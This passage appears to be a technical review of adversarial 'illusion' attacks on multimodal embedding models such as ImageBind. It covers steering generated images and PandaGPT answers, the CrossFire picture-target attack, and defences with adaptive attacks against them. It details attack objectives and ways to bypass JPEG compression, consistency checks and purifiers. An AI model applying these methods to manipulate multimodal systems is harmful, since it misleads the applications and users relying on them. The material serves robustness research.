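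Much of the explanation is that accuracy falls even without an attack, from 85% on the original photographs to 42% on pictures generated from their embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues reconstructed images from more and more of a CLIP embedding's principal components, the directions in which embeddings vary most. The first components were enough to show what kinds of object were in the scene, while later ones added their exact form. A decoder that draws the broad content correctly but misses the finer detail may easily produce the wrong ImageNet class.

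The text target also has an advantage over a photograph because it is a stock phrase, such as "A photo of a dog", whose embedding contains little besides the class. The illusion therefore directs the decoder towards what the classifier tests. A photograph of a dog on a crowded beach has an embedding that also reflects the people, the sand and the weather. A picture generated from it could match the scene and still fail the test because the dog is too small or the classifier labels the picture "seashore".

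*AudioToken* (Yariv, Gat and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. It compared ways of generating pictures for the soundtracks in VGGSound, a collection of video clips labelled by what can be heard. By the paper's measure, pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the written class labels matched the class 71% of the time, while real frames from the videos matched it only 55% of the time. Pictures generated from a class name are often more typical of the class than real scenes are.

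So the attack's higher score means that illusions produce the requested class more often, not that BindDiffusion preserves illusions better than it preserves photographs. A fairer comparison would give BindDiffusion the embeddings of the target texts themselves. This would show roughly how well an illusion could do if it matched its target perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

### How close an illusion must be to control a picture

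Ramesh and colleagues give an example of an input that fools a classifier but not a generator. They used a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" on it. CLIP's classifier gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the apple 0.02%, but the decoder still generated apples from the same embedding and never an iPod.

Probabilities like these exaggerate small differences between embeddings. CLIP usually multiplies cosine similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities, so a difference of only 0.085 in cosine similarity makes one label 5,000 times as probable as another. The classifier only picks the closest label, but the decoder uses the whole embedding, the rest of which still described an apple in this case.

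The query-based attack by Zhang and colleagues shows the same difference for small perturbations. The attack repeatedly changes part of the image at random, sends the result to the encoder, and keeps the change if the loss falls. Zhang and colleagues describe a loss that rewards similarity with the target and penalises similarity with other labels:

$$L=-\cos(u,t)+\log\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(u,t_k)\big)$$

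Here *u* is the image's embedding, *t* is the target's, and each *t*ₖ belongs to a label that is neither the target nor a description of the photograph. The paper's printed formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which is probably a misprint because it would also reward similarity with the other labels.

The early-stopped ImageBind illusions needed about 19,000 queries on average and fooled the classifier 98% of the time, at a mean alignment of 0.26. The target label never came first for pictures generated from them, and it was in the top five for only 3%. When the attack used all 100,000 queries, mean alignment rose to 0.37, and the target label came first for 38% of generated pictures and was in the top five for 58%. Classification success stayed at 98%, so it did not reflect the attacker's increased control over the generated pictures.

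Splitting the embedding into a part along the target and a residual, as before, helps explain the failure at an alignment of 0.26. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to 1, and the target's share of that total is only 7% at 0.26, rising to 13% at 0.37, 52% at 0.72 and 91% at 0.955. At 0.26, the illusion may therefore match the target label better than the other labels while most of its embedding still represents something else.

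Alignment with the text explains only part of an image's effect. Ordinary photographs have an alignment of only about 0.29 with their correct labels, yet BindDiffusion generates correct images from 42% of them. Most of a dog photograph's residual probably also represents a dog, through visual details that the word "dog" doesn't capture. There is no reason to expect an illusion's residual to support the target, so the illusion needs a higher alignment to have the same effect on the generated image.

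Akbarian and colleagues ran the gradient-based attack until the classifier gave the generated picture the target label, then recorded the alignment. The mean alignment was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.12. About 98% of the successful attacks fell at or below a threshold of 0.8.

This first success is easier to achieve than reliable control. If the decoder uses new random noise each time, each check gives the attacker another chance at a successful picture. With a 64% chance per picture, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. This may also explain why Akbarian and colleagues found that attacks reaching 0.8 consistently succeeded, although single pictures from illusions at 0.72 succeeded only 62% of the time.

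Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) report the longest series of measurements from one set-up in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*. They applied Zhang and colleagues' method to 100 ImageNet photographs at several perturbation bounds, then used BindDiffusion to generate pictures from the results. The target for every photograph was "A huge tiger". A generated picture counted as a success if OpenCLIP chose "A tiger" from a list of ten animals.

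| Mean alignment with target | Pictures given the target label | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0% | Zhang and colleagues, queries, stopped early |
| 0.37 | 38% | Zhang and colleagues, 100,000 queries |
| 0.55 | 19% | Dou and colleagues, bound of 1/255 |
| 0.72 | 48% | Dou and colleagues, 4/255 |
| 0.72 | 62% | Akbarian and colleagues, released illusions, 16/255 |
| 0.86 | 49% | Dou and colleagues, 8/255 |
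| 0.93 | 51% | Dou and colleagues, 16/255 |
| 0.96 | 57% | Dou and colleagues, 32/255 |

These points don't form a single curve. The query-based attack controls 38% of pictures at an alignment of 0.37, twice as many as the gradient-based attack controls at 0.55 in Dou and colleagues' test. The query-based attack's loss could be part of the reason. Cosine similarities with the other labels vary little, so the logarithm in the loss behaves almost like their average. Penalising this average moves the embedding away from what all label texts have in common and towards what distinguishes the target. A gradient-based illusion can gain alignment from both the common and the distinguishing parts, but the common part probably has very little effect on what the decoder draws.

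The choice of targets and the scoring also differ. Zhang and colleagues used random ImageNet labels and a classifier with 1,000 classes, while Dou and colleagues used one target and ten possible answers. Dou and colleagues' rate at 0.72 is 14 points lower than Akbarian and colleagues', even though having fewer possible answers should make success easier. When every illusion has the same target sentence, the result depends heavily on how well BindDiffusion draws that one subject from a text-like embedding.

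In Dou and colleagues' series, success more than doubles as alignment rises from 0.55 to 0.72, then rises by only nine percentage points up to 0.96. The pattern was similar on MS-COCO photographs, where the rate rose from 16% at an alignment of 0.61 to 53% at 0.77, but only to 64% at 0.96. Raising the alignment beyond about 0.75 had little effect on the generated image. The remaining failures may come from the decoder's difficulty with text embeddings, since Dou and colleagues' own attack, CrossFire, which targets an image of the tiger instead of the sentence, reached much higher rates.

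Illusions seem to start controlling the generated picture at an alignment somewhere above the organic level of 0.29, and this control seems to become common between 0.5 and 0.75. Finding a more exact threshold would require saving the same illusions at many stages of one optimisation and generating several pictures at each stage. Researchers could then separate the effect of alignment from the effects of the target, the scoring method and random variation between pictures.

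Zhang and colleagues attacked Amazon's proprietary Titan embedding model by combining transferred illusions with queries. They fooled classification for 42% of images but did not test generation.

### Text generated from altered pictures

To test text generation, Zhang and colleagues altered thermal pictures from LLVIP to match the sentence "A criminal with a gun". They asked PandaGPT "What's in the image?" and then asked GPT-4o whether the answer described anything unsafe. GPT-4o flagged none of the answers about unaltered pictures. For altered pictures, the share flagged is 68% in the paper's results table but 64% in its text. The 64% may be a slip, since it matches the success rate for image generation. With about 100 pictures, the sampling uncertainty is larger than the difference.

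The test uses thermal pictures but doesn't measure attacks on ImageBind's thermal encoder. PandaGPT works poorly with thermal embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues passed the pictures through the encoder for ordinary images, in effect testing grey photographs. This helped the attack because Su and colleagues had trained PandaGPT on embeddings from the image encoder, and because attackers can move those embeddings much further than thermal ones with the same perturbation. At 16/255, illusions made with the thermal encoder have a mean alignment of only 0.42 with their targets. Control was still unreliable at similar alignments in the picture tests, so a test of the thermal encoder might well give a lower success rate.

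The question to GPT-4o is also broad. PandaGPT's answer could mention a knife, a fight or a dangerous road and still count as unsafe, even though the target describes a criminal with a gun. The 0% rate for unaltered pictures shows that GPT-4o wasn't calling all street scenes unsafe. The test is therefore good evidence that the attack can introduce a threat into a harmless description, but weaker evidence that an attacker can choose the threat. Zhang and colleagues also used only one target, which may be easier or harder than most for PandaGPT to describe.

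Dou and colleagues used a more specific measure, counting an attack with the target "A huge tiger" as successful only if PandaGPT's text contained the word "tiger". On ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded 12% of the time at 1/255, 36% at 4/255, 47% at 16/255, and 51% at 32/255. These rates are all somewhat lower than those for generated pictures in the same test, possibly because PandaGPT is harder to control than BindDiffusion. The scoring could equally explain the gap, since "a large striped cat" would fail the word test, while a matching picture would probably pass as a tiger among ten animals.

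Akbarian and colleagues also generated text from altered images in 2025. They used a sentence-embedding model to compare each description with the original and target labels. This score gives partial credit for related words, but it doesn't show how often the attacker's content appeared. The average similarity to the target could rise because a few descriptions matched it exactly or because many moved slightly towards it. Their results therefore don't show whether the true success rate is closer to Zhang and colleagues' 68% or Dou and colleagues' 47%.

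The user's question also affects PandaGPT's output, because PandaGPT combines it with the vector. The same illusion might produce a long description in response to "What's in the image?" but have no visible effect on the answer to a question about the weather.

### Pictures generated from altered sounds

Zhang and colleagues give only selected examples of generation from altered sounds, without success rates. BindDiffusion works less well on sounds than on photographs, even when the sounds are unaltered. Zhang and colleagues describe its pictures from many unaltered inputs as rather poor. Yariv and colleagues measured a similar system by giving ImageBind's sound embeddings to Stability AI's unCLIP decoder. Its pictures matched the sound's VGGSound class 39% of the time, compared with 71% for pictures generated from the class labels. The decoder was trained on embeddings of images, and only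 ImageBind's training brings sound embeddings close to them.

An attacker might therefore make the subject of the generated picture clearer. With a perturbation bound of 0.05, sound illusions against ImageBind reach a mean alignment of 0.78 to 0.86 with text. When photograph illusions are that closely aligned, the attacker controls about half the generated pictures or more. Sound illusions should have a broadly similar effect because BindDiffusion receives only the vector, unless sounds leave something in the residual that disturbs the decoder. This is still a prediction, and the photograph results show that the effect can depend heavily on the target and the scoring.

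Dou and colleagues extended their tests to recordings from AudioCaps and AudioSet, with "A tiger is barking" as the target. The target is odd because tigers don't bark, and the scoring checks only for the tiger. A success therefore shows that the attacker can introduce a tiger into the output, but not that the generator captured the barking.

### Generators that use other connections

Some systems pass the embedding through a trained connector before it reaches the image generator. *GlueGen* (Qin, 2023) connects AudioCLIP to Stable Diffusion with a network called GlueNet, which translates the encoder's output into a form that the image generator can use. An illusion against AudioCLIP would have to keep its meaning through this translation. If GlueNet was trained only on ordinary sounds, it might produce unexpected output for an embedding that lies unusually close to that of a text. An attacker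 with access to the connector could include it in the optimisation, but the illusion would then be tailored to one application.

AudioToken does not use the joint embedding space. Yariv and colleagues train a small network to turn features from several layers of a sound classifier into one extra word, which follows "A photo of a" in Stable Diffusion's prompt. Its pictures matched the sound's class 45% of the time, somewhat more often than the ImageBind version's did. There is no particular reason to expect an illusion computed on ImageBind to work on this system, because the sound classifier has different weights and a different output. A separate attack on the classifier might still succeed.

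PandaGPT takes one vector for a whole image, but many chat models that accept images now take a sequence of vectors for different parts of it. Moving one summary vector towards a sentence's embedding does not necessarily move all the others, so the PandaGPT results are a poor guide to these models. The results are still relevant to applications that generate directly from a single shared embedding.

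## The gap between modalities and the choice of target

An attacker who wants a generator to draw a tiger can alter a photograph so that its embedding moves toward that of the sentence "A huge tiger" or that of a picture of a tiger. The two targets mean much the same thing, but their embeddings lie far apart. Dou and colleagues found that the picture works much better as a target. Their attack, CrossFire, first turns the target text into a picture or a sound, depending on which type of input the attacker wants to alter.

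### Same meaning, different region

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name. They found that CLIP and similar models place pictures and text in separate regions of the joint space, and they measured the gap as the difference between the two mean embeddings:

$$\vec\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of a picture and *y*ᵢ is the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. For 5,000 captioned pictures embedded with CLIP, the length of this difference was 0.82. It would be close to 0 if the picture and caption embeddings were fully mixed.

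A made-up four-dimensional space shows how embeddings can still match despite the gap between modalities. The first two dimensions record the modality and the other two record the content.

| Input | Picture | Text | Dog | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Photograph of a violin | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The word "dog" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The word "violin" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

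The dog photograph has a cosine of 0.36 with "dog" and 0 with "violin", so a zero-shot classifier labels it correctly. But its cosine with the violin photograph is 0.64, so it is closer to that photograph than to the word "dog". The gap between the modalities in this example is 1.13.

ImageBind's embeddings follow the same pattern. Dou and colleagues found that a real photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with a generated picture of a tiger, but only 0.29 with the text "A huge tiger". Unaltered ImageNet photographs had a mean similarity of 0.42 with the generated picture and 0.03 with the text. On average, then, an arbitrary photograph was closer to the generated picture than the real tiger photograph was to the text.

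These cosines also give a rough estimate of ImageBind's gap. The squared length of a group's mean embedding is about the average cosine between different members of the group. If that average is 0.42 for both pictures and texts, and unrelated pictures and texts have a cosine of 0.09, the gap is √(0.42 + 0.42 − 0.18), or about 0.81. The 0.42 for texts is a guess, and the 0.42 for pictures comes from a single target picture.

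### Why training leaves a gap

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the starting weights and the training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs to a narrow region of the embedding space, and a network with different random weights maps them to a different region. Contrastive training then keeps the regions apart. When the researchers trained a CLIP model from a random start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, training widened the gap from 0.04 to 0.75.

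In the four-dimensional example, closing the gap would leave the loss unchanged, because every picture-text similarity would rise by the same 0.64. Real data also contain pictures and captions that are hard to tell apart. In a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, a gap lowered the loss at low temperatures only when the data included such examples.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even in an idealised set-up without these factors, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training and captions that omit much of what a picture shows. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-style models.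 ImageBind should have whatever gap OpenCLIP had, since its developers froze both encoders they took from OpenCLIP.

The gap between modalities doesn't prevent an attack. An attacker can alter a photograph so that its embedding almost matches a sentence's embedding, but the photograph's embedding then lies where text embeddings normally lie.

### CrossFire's objective

CrossFire uses Stable Diffusion to turn the target text *t* into a picture, or Stable Audio to turn it into a sound. With *t*ᵥ for the result, *v* for the original input and *f* for the encoder that handles both, the attacker solves

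$$\min_{\delta}\left\lVert\frac{f(t_v)}{\lVert f(t_v)\rVert}-\frac{f(v+\delta)}{\lVert f(v+\delta)\rVert}\right\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The printed version divides by the squared length of each vector, which is probably a misprint, since the paper calls the results normalised.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, twice the loss that Zhang and colleagues use. Doubling a loss doesn't change the sign of any gradient, so both attacks take the same steps if they have the same target. CrossFire's main change is the target, which means the attacker no longer needs the text encoder but does need a generator for the modality of the input.

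Dou and colleagues also ran CrossFire without normalisation. At a bound of 16/255 on ImageNet, success fell from 98% to 94% for generated pictures and from 87% to 85% for generated text. They conclude that normalisation matters, especially for text. But ImageBind's public code already scales image embeddings to length 1, so with that code the two versions should be identical for photographs. The differences may reflect variation between runs or an unreported change in the set-up. On STL-10, another set of photographs, text success at the same bound was slightly higher without normalisation, at 87% against 85%.

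### Results on photographs

The table compares the two targets in Dou and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs. The photographs start much closer to the target picture than to the other target, so the figure in brackets gives the share of the possible rise in alignment that the attack achieved, (*a* − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₀), where *a*₀ and *a* are the alignment before and after the attack.

| Perturbation bound | Sentence as target: alignment | Sentence: success, pictures / text | Picture as target: alignment | Picture: success, pictures / text |
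|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.03 | 0% / 0% | 0.42 | 0% / 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.55 (0.54) | 19% / 12% | 0.64 (0.38) | 23% / 19% |
| 4/255 | 0.72 (0.71) | 48% / 36% | 0.77 (0.60) | 76% / 72% |
| 8/255 | 0.86 (0.86) | 49% / 42% | 0.92 (0.86) | 93% / 79% |
| 16/255 | 0.93 (0.93) | 51% / 47% | 0.97 (0.95) | 98% / 87% |
| 32/255 | 0.96 (0.96) | 57% / 51% | 0.99 (0.98) | 99% / 94% |

The raw alignments overstate how well CrossFire moves embeddings, because it starts closer to its target. At 1/255, it turns the embedding by about 15 degrees, from 65 to 50 degrees away from the target. The attack on the sentence turns it by about 32 degrees, from 88 to about 56.

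At 8/255, both attacks achieve 86% of the possible rise, but aiming at the picture instead of the sentence nearly doubles the success rate for both pictures and text. A closer match therefore can't explain most of CrossFire's advantage. The choice of original photograph also seems to matter little. At 16/255, CrossFire controlled 96% to 97% of generated pictures when the originals came from MS-COCO, STL-10 or a collection of paintings, while the attack aimed at the sentence controlled 51% to 59%.

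### Do decoders respond poorly to text-like vectors?

The obvious explanation is that generators trained on image embeddings handle text-like vectors poorly. Ramesh and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this, because they also trained a decoder on text embeddings. Its FID was 9.16 (lower is better), close to that of their full system, while the decoder trained on image embeddings scored 16.55 when given text embeddings. The text embeddings evidently held enough information for good images, so most of the loss in quality came from using a decoder that had not been trained on them.

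Decoders that write text have a similar problem in the opposite direction. *Training Audio Captioning Models without Audio* (2023) trains a caption generator on text embeddings and then gives it sound embeddings. Because the two kinds of embeddings don't occupy the same region, the developers can't simply swap encoders. They bridge the gap by adding random noise to the text embeddings during training or by fitting a small linear adapter.

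FID measures how realistic a set of pictures looks, but an attacker mainly cares about what the pictures show. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov (2025), in *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion*, tested what pictures from another image-embedding decoder, Kandinsky 2.2, show. They used a benchmark that checks for the requested colours, shapes, textures and spatial relations. Text embeddings fed straight to the decoder scored 0.457, compared with 0.410 for embeddings from a network trained to convert text into picture embeddings. The pictures made straight from text embeddings looked less realistic, and the researchers suspect that the benchmark rewards matching content too generously.

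They also optimised embeddings towards a text embedding using 1 − cos, the same loss used to make illusions. Embeddings with an alignment of about 0.63 scored 0.253, those at 0.84 scored 0.397, and those at 0.93 scored 0.450, almost as high as the text embedding itself. So in Kandinsky, a vector near a text embedding can control content well. BindDiffusion uses a different decoder, which may handle such vectors less well, but they won't necessarily fail.

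The wording of the target may matter as much as its region. When the target sentence is "A huge tiger", the published PandaGPT answers include elephants, bears and giraffes as well as tigers. Most of the answers describe a large animal in a room full of people, so "huge" seems to have carried over to the output more reliably than "tiger".

At the largest bound, AudioCaps recordings aimed at "A tiger is barking" produced a tiger in 87% of pictures, compared with 57% for ImageNet photographs aimed at "A huge tiger". Both sets of illusions were very close to their target sentences, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.96, so the decoder received something near a pure text embedding in both cases. The residuals differ, but the change of sentence more likely explains the 30-point difference. That difference is a large part of CrossFire's 42-point advantage on photographs at the same bound.

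Some of CrossFire's advantage therefore probably comes from text embeddings occupying their own region, and some of the rest from an unlucky choice of sentence. Repeating the photograph test with twenty sentences about tigers and twenty pictures of tigers would separate the two effects.

### Sounds

| Bound, AudioCaps recordings | Sentence as target: alignment | Sentence: success, pictures / text | Sound as target: alignment | Sound: success, pictures / text |
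|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.17 | 0% / 0% | 0.19 | 0% / 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 19% / 14% | 0.73 | 87% / 76% |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 76% / 51% | 0.97 | 94% / 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 87% / 77% | 0.99 | 97% / 90% |

CrossFire starts almost no closer to its target, but at a bound of 0.01 it gets far closer than the attack on the sentence does. A sound's embedding may be easier to move toward that of another sound than toward that of a sentence. At similar alignments, 0.73 for the sound and 0.76 for the sentence, the advantage shrinks to 11 points for pictures and 25 for text.

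The decoder explanation fits these results less well because BindDiffusion's decoder was not trained on sound embeddings either. It could still hold if ImageBind places sounds closer to pictures than it places text, which is plausible because the sound encoder was trained to align sounds directly with pictures.

Dou and colleagues also report a test on AudioCLIP, but its results are hard to accept. CrossFire's success rates for pictures and its alignments are identical to those for ImageBind at every bound, although one encoder takes waveforms and the other spectrograms. The attack on the sentence reaches an alignment of 0.94, while Zhang and colleagues got no higher than 0.49 with AudioCLIP on recordings from the same collection. Either the test used ImageBind's encoder by mistake or the set-up differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

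### Encoders the attacker doesn't know

In another test, the attacker used ImageBind while the application used OpenCLIP. At 16/255, CrossFire succeeded for 92% of pictures and 81% of texts, compared with 50% and 41% when the target was the sentence. ImageBind's image encoder came from OpenCLIP, although Dou and colleagues present this as an attack on an unknown encoder. PandaGPT can interpret only vectors that lie roughly where ImageBind would put them, so the 81% rate suggests that the two encoders produce nearly the same vectors. The test therefore gives no reason to expect success on an unrelated encoder.

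Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence from an earlier use of the same idea in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They gave each ImageNet photograph a random target caption and used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture matching that caption. They then altered the photographs by up to 8/255, using public encoders such as CLIP, and asked other models to describe them. They scored each answer by its similarity to the target caption.

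| Model that describes the photograph | Unaltered | Sentence as target | Picture as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The picture was a better target than the text for all three models, though neither attack worked well on LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues suspect that aiming at text overfits the encoder used for the attack. Because they used random captions, this is better evidence than CrossFire's single tiger example that pictures are often the better target, but the results concern transfer between models, not how a decoder treats the text region. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) also replaces the target text with a matching picture, to attack GPT-4o and other commercial models.

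### How far the 98% generalises

CrossFire's main results come from one target per modality, ten candidate labels and 3,000 steps of descent. One good picture of a tiger can produce success on all 100 photographs, and one poorly chosen sentence can lower the other attack's success rate. The 51% success rate with the sentence as target therefore doesn't contradict the 64% that Zhang and colleagues measured with random targets.

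CrossFire does much worse with the target "A dog is playing ball", where the ten possible labels all describe dogs. At 16/255, its success rate dropped from 56% to 26% for pictures and from 14% to 4% for texts. A text had to include both "dog" and "ball" to count as a success. All the published CrossFire answers mention a dog with a ball, so with a success rate this low they are very unlikely to be a random sample.

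### When to aim at text

A sentence is the better target when the application compares the input with text. Using CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, Zhao and colleagues found that photographs aimed at the target caption had a similarity of 0.570 to it, while photographs aimed at the generated picture had a similarity of 0.302 to the caption. The generated picture scored only 0.313, and an illusion aimed at a picture will usually get no closer to the caption than the picture does. In ImageBind, such an illusion would match the target label only about as well as an ordinary photograph matches its own label, so a zero-shot classifier would often choose another label, whereas an illusion aimed at the label itself rarely fails.

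Some targets have no good picture. An image generator can draw a tiger, but it is less clear what it should draw for Magritte's "Everything we see hides another thing." Attacks on thermal, depth or motion inputs would need generators for those modalities, and these are much rarer than image and sound generators.

A target picture also includes details that the attacker may not want and that a sentence would leave unspecified. Nearly all the published PandaGPT answers for CrossFire describe a cartoon tiger standing on its hind legs, presumably because the target picture showed one. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) found that pictures generated from an image embedding often keep the position of objects in the original.

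An attacker who doesn't know the application could aim at the average of the sentence's and the picture's embeddings, each scaled to length 1. If the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.3, their average has a cosine of √((1 + 0.3)/2), about 0.81, with each. An illusion close to that average would match the text far better than any real photograph does and still be fairly close to the picture's embedding in the image region. Neither Dou and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report trying this target.

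## What it takes for a binding model to resist illusions

Researchers use "robustness" for three ways a defence against illusions can work. The system may still give the right label after an attacker alters the input, it may give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted, or the encoder may keep the altered input's embedding close to the original's. A defence can achieve one of these without the others.

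For a classifier, keeping the right label is harder than rejecting the target. If the right label ranks first, no target on the same list can, whereas a classifier that gave random wrong answers to altered inputs would also rarely give the attacker's label. Keeping the embedding in place protects every downstream task at once, including tasks that have no labels. If *u* and *u*′ are the embeddings before and after the attack, both of length 1, then for any third embedding *z* of length 1

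$$|u'\cdot z-u\cdot z|\;\le\;\lVert u'-u\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,u')}$$

In ImageBind, a photograph's similarity to its true label is on average 0.20 higher than its similarity to a random label. A gap of that size is certain to survive if neither similarity changes by more than 0.10, which requires a cosine above 0.995 between *u* and *u*′, or an angle below 5.7 degrees. Larger changes to the embedding are often harmless if no attacker chose their direction. When Akbarian and colleagues passed unaltered photographs through a generative model, the embeddings rotated by about 22 degrees, and BindDiffusion still generated the right object about as often as before.

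### JPEG compression and consistency checks

The defences that need the least computation change the input before it reaches the encoder. JPEG compression, for example, converts small blocks of an image into frequencies and rounds the results, most coarsely for fine detail. People hardly notice the loss, but an illusion may depend on that detail. Zhang and colleagues found that compression reduced the success rate of ImageBind illusions in classification from 100% to 5%, and their mean alignment with the target from 0.77 to 0.17. For AudioCLIP, the success rate fell from 100% to 27%.

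JPEG compression includes a rounding step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation to include compression in the attack's optimisation. After compression, the new illusions succeeded 88% of the time against ImageBind and 94% against AudioCLIP. Without compression, they succeeded only 72% of the time against ImageBind, so the attack is less effective if the attacker wrongly assumes that the application compresses its inputs.

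The new ImageBind illusions evade the defense but align less closely with their targets, which the classification rates don't show. After compression, their mean alignment was only 0.40, about half that of ordinary illusions without compression. This is enough to fool zero-shot classification in most cases but probably too low to control a generator reliably. Zhang and colleagues didn't test generation from these images.

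An application can also compare an image's embedding with the embeddings of slightly changed copies. Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, small geometric changes, colour changes, mirroring and perspective changes. For ImageBind, unaltered photographs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.88 with their copies, compared with 0.37 for ordinary illusions. JPEG-resistant illusions scored 0.78, close enough to overlap with unaltered photographs.

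The scores of these illusions only partly overlap with those of ordinary photographs, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the illusions defeat the check. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with the reported standard deviations, a threshold of 0.83 would catch about 71% of the JPEG-resistant illusions but wrongly flag 23% of ordinary photographs, which is too many false alarms for most applications. For AudioCLIP, where the averages were 0.89 and 0.68, a threshold of 0.80 would catch about 87% and wrongly flag 6%, which might still be useful. These illusions were optimised only to survive compression, so an attacker who also optimised for the other changes would probably be harder to catch.

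### The same changes against CrossFire

CrossFire, which targets a generated picture or sound instead of a sentence, seems to still work after such changes without any preparation for them. Dou and colleagues tested it with a bound of 16/255 for photographs and 0.05 for sounds.

| Change before encoding | Generated pictures showing the target | Generated texts naming the target |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no change | 98% | 87% |
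| Doubled in size | 97% | 87% |
| Halved in size | 97% | 85% |
| Rotated by a random angle | 97% | 86% |
| JPEG compression | 91% | 79% |
| Denoised with a diffusion model | 87% | 75% |
| Sound, no change | 94% | 86% |
| Denoised with a diffusion model | 89% | 81% |

Doubling the size is a weak test because ImageBind takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the enlarged image is shrunk again before encoding. The rotation result is much more surprising because a CrossFire image can apparently be rotated by any angle and still produce a tiger, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' test, even mirroring an ordinary illusion reduced its cosine similarity with its original version to 0.40.

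An illusion may survive defences better when its target is a picture rather than a sentence, perhaps because coarser patterns can move an input's embedding close to another picture's. But Dou and colleagues didn't test the sentence-based attack against the same defences, and they don't report the JPEG quality or the alignment that remained after each change. The gap between their results and Zhang and colleagues' could therefore come from weak defence settings. Testing both attacks against one set of defences would settle this.

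### Purification and voting

Akbarian and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to remove the perturbation. The VAE compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, adds random noise to them, and decodes the result into a new image. Because it was trained on ordinary images, it tends to reproduce their usual content and drop the attacker's pattern. The full defence generates ten such images from each input, runs each through ImageBind and the downstream task, and takes the most common label.

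In the main test, BindDiffusion generated a picture from each embedding, and a separate classifier labelled the picture. The middle columns of the table show the results for illusions, and the last column shows how the defence affected unaltered photographs.

| Processing before ImageBind | Illusion's cosine with the unaltered photograph | Attacker's label first / in top five | Right label first, illusion | Right label first, unaltered photograph |
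|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 62% / 90% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG compression | 0.78 | 0% / 2% | 25% | 37% |
| Blurring | 0.74 | 0% / 0% | 26% | 29% |
| Small geometric change | 0.78 | 0% / 1% | 32% | 36% |
| Mirroring | 0.66 | 0% / 2% | 17% | 45% |
| VAE, one sample | 0.82 | 0% / 2% | 22% | 43% |
| VAE, vote over ten | 0.82 | 0% / 2% | 43% | 46% |
| Diffusion model, vote over ten | 0.81 | 0% / 3% | 34% | 45% |

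Even mirroring the image reduces the attacker's success to 0%, just as the VAE does, because the attacker prepared for none of these changes. The defences differ in how often they recover the right label, and the VAE with voting does best by a clear margin. With it, the model labels altered photographs correctly as often as it labels unaltered ones without a defence.

Most of that advantage comes from the vote. With a single sample, the VAE recovers the right label for 22% of illusions, slightly less than JPEG compression does. BindDiffusion starts from random noise, so several pictures generated from a JPEG-compressed image would also differ, and a vote over them might help. Akbarian and colleagues give only their own method ten attempts, so their comparison doesn't show how much the VAE itself contributes.

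The cosine that Akbarian and colleagues report rising from 0.11 to 0.82 must measure similarity to the unaltered photograph's embedding, although their list of contributions describes it as similarity to the correct text label. Unaltered photographs score 1 on this measure, whereas photographs normally have a cosine of about 0.29 with their labels. JPEG compression reaches almost the same value, 0.78.

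Voting also works only for tasks with discrete answers, such as labels, because ten generated pictures or descriptions usually have no most common value. When Akbarian and colleagues scored PandaGPT-style text generation, using more samples did not significantly improve the results. They call the defence task-agnostic, but that fits the purification step better than the vote. A search engine could average the ten purified embeddings instead, but they don't test this.

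Voting may also take longer than reported. The VAE takes about 0.3 seconds and the rest of the pipeline takes 18, so the overhead is below 2%. But the method runs the rest of the pipeline on each of the ten purified images. Unless the 18 seconds already cover all ten runs, voting makes processing take up to ten times as long.

### Was the attack on the purifier strong enough?

To test an attacker who knows about the defence, Akbarian and colleagues put the VAE inside the attack's optimisation loop. They limited each attack to 3,000 steps and counted it as successful if it reached an alignment of 0.8 with the target. Without the VAE, attacks generally succeeded in fewer than 1,000 steps. With the VAE, every attack failed, and most ended with an alignment below 0.19.

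The threshold of 0.8 is very demanding, since some illusions control a generated picture at an alignment of about 0.5 and can fool a classifier at 0.26. But the threshold doesn't explain the failure, because an alignment below 0.19 would seldom be enough for either. The optimisation raises a more serious doubt, because the VAE adds fresh noise on each pass and a gradient computed from one pass may partly reflect that noise. Attackers can average the gradient over many passes or restart from several random perturbations. Akbarian and colleagues mention neither method, and they attribute the failure partly to the VAE disrupting the flow of gradients.

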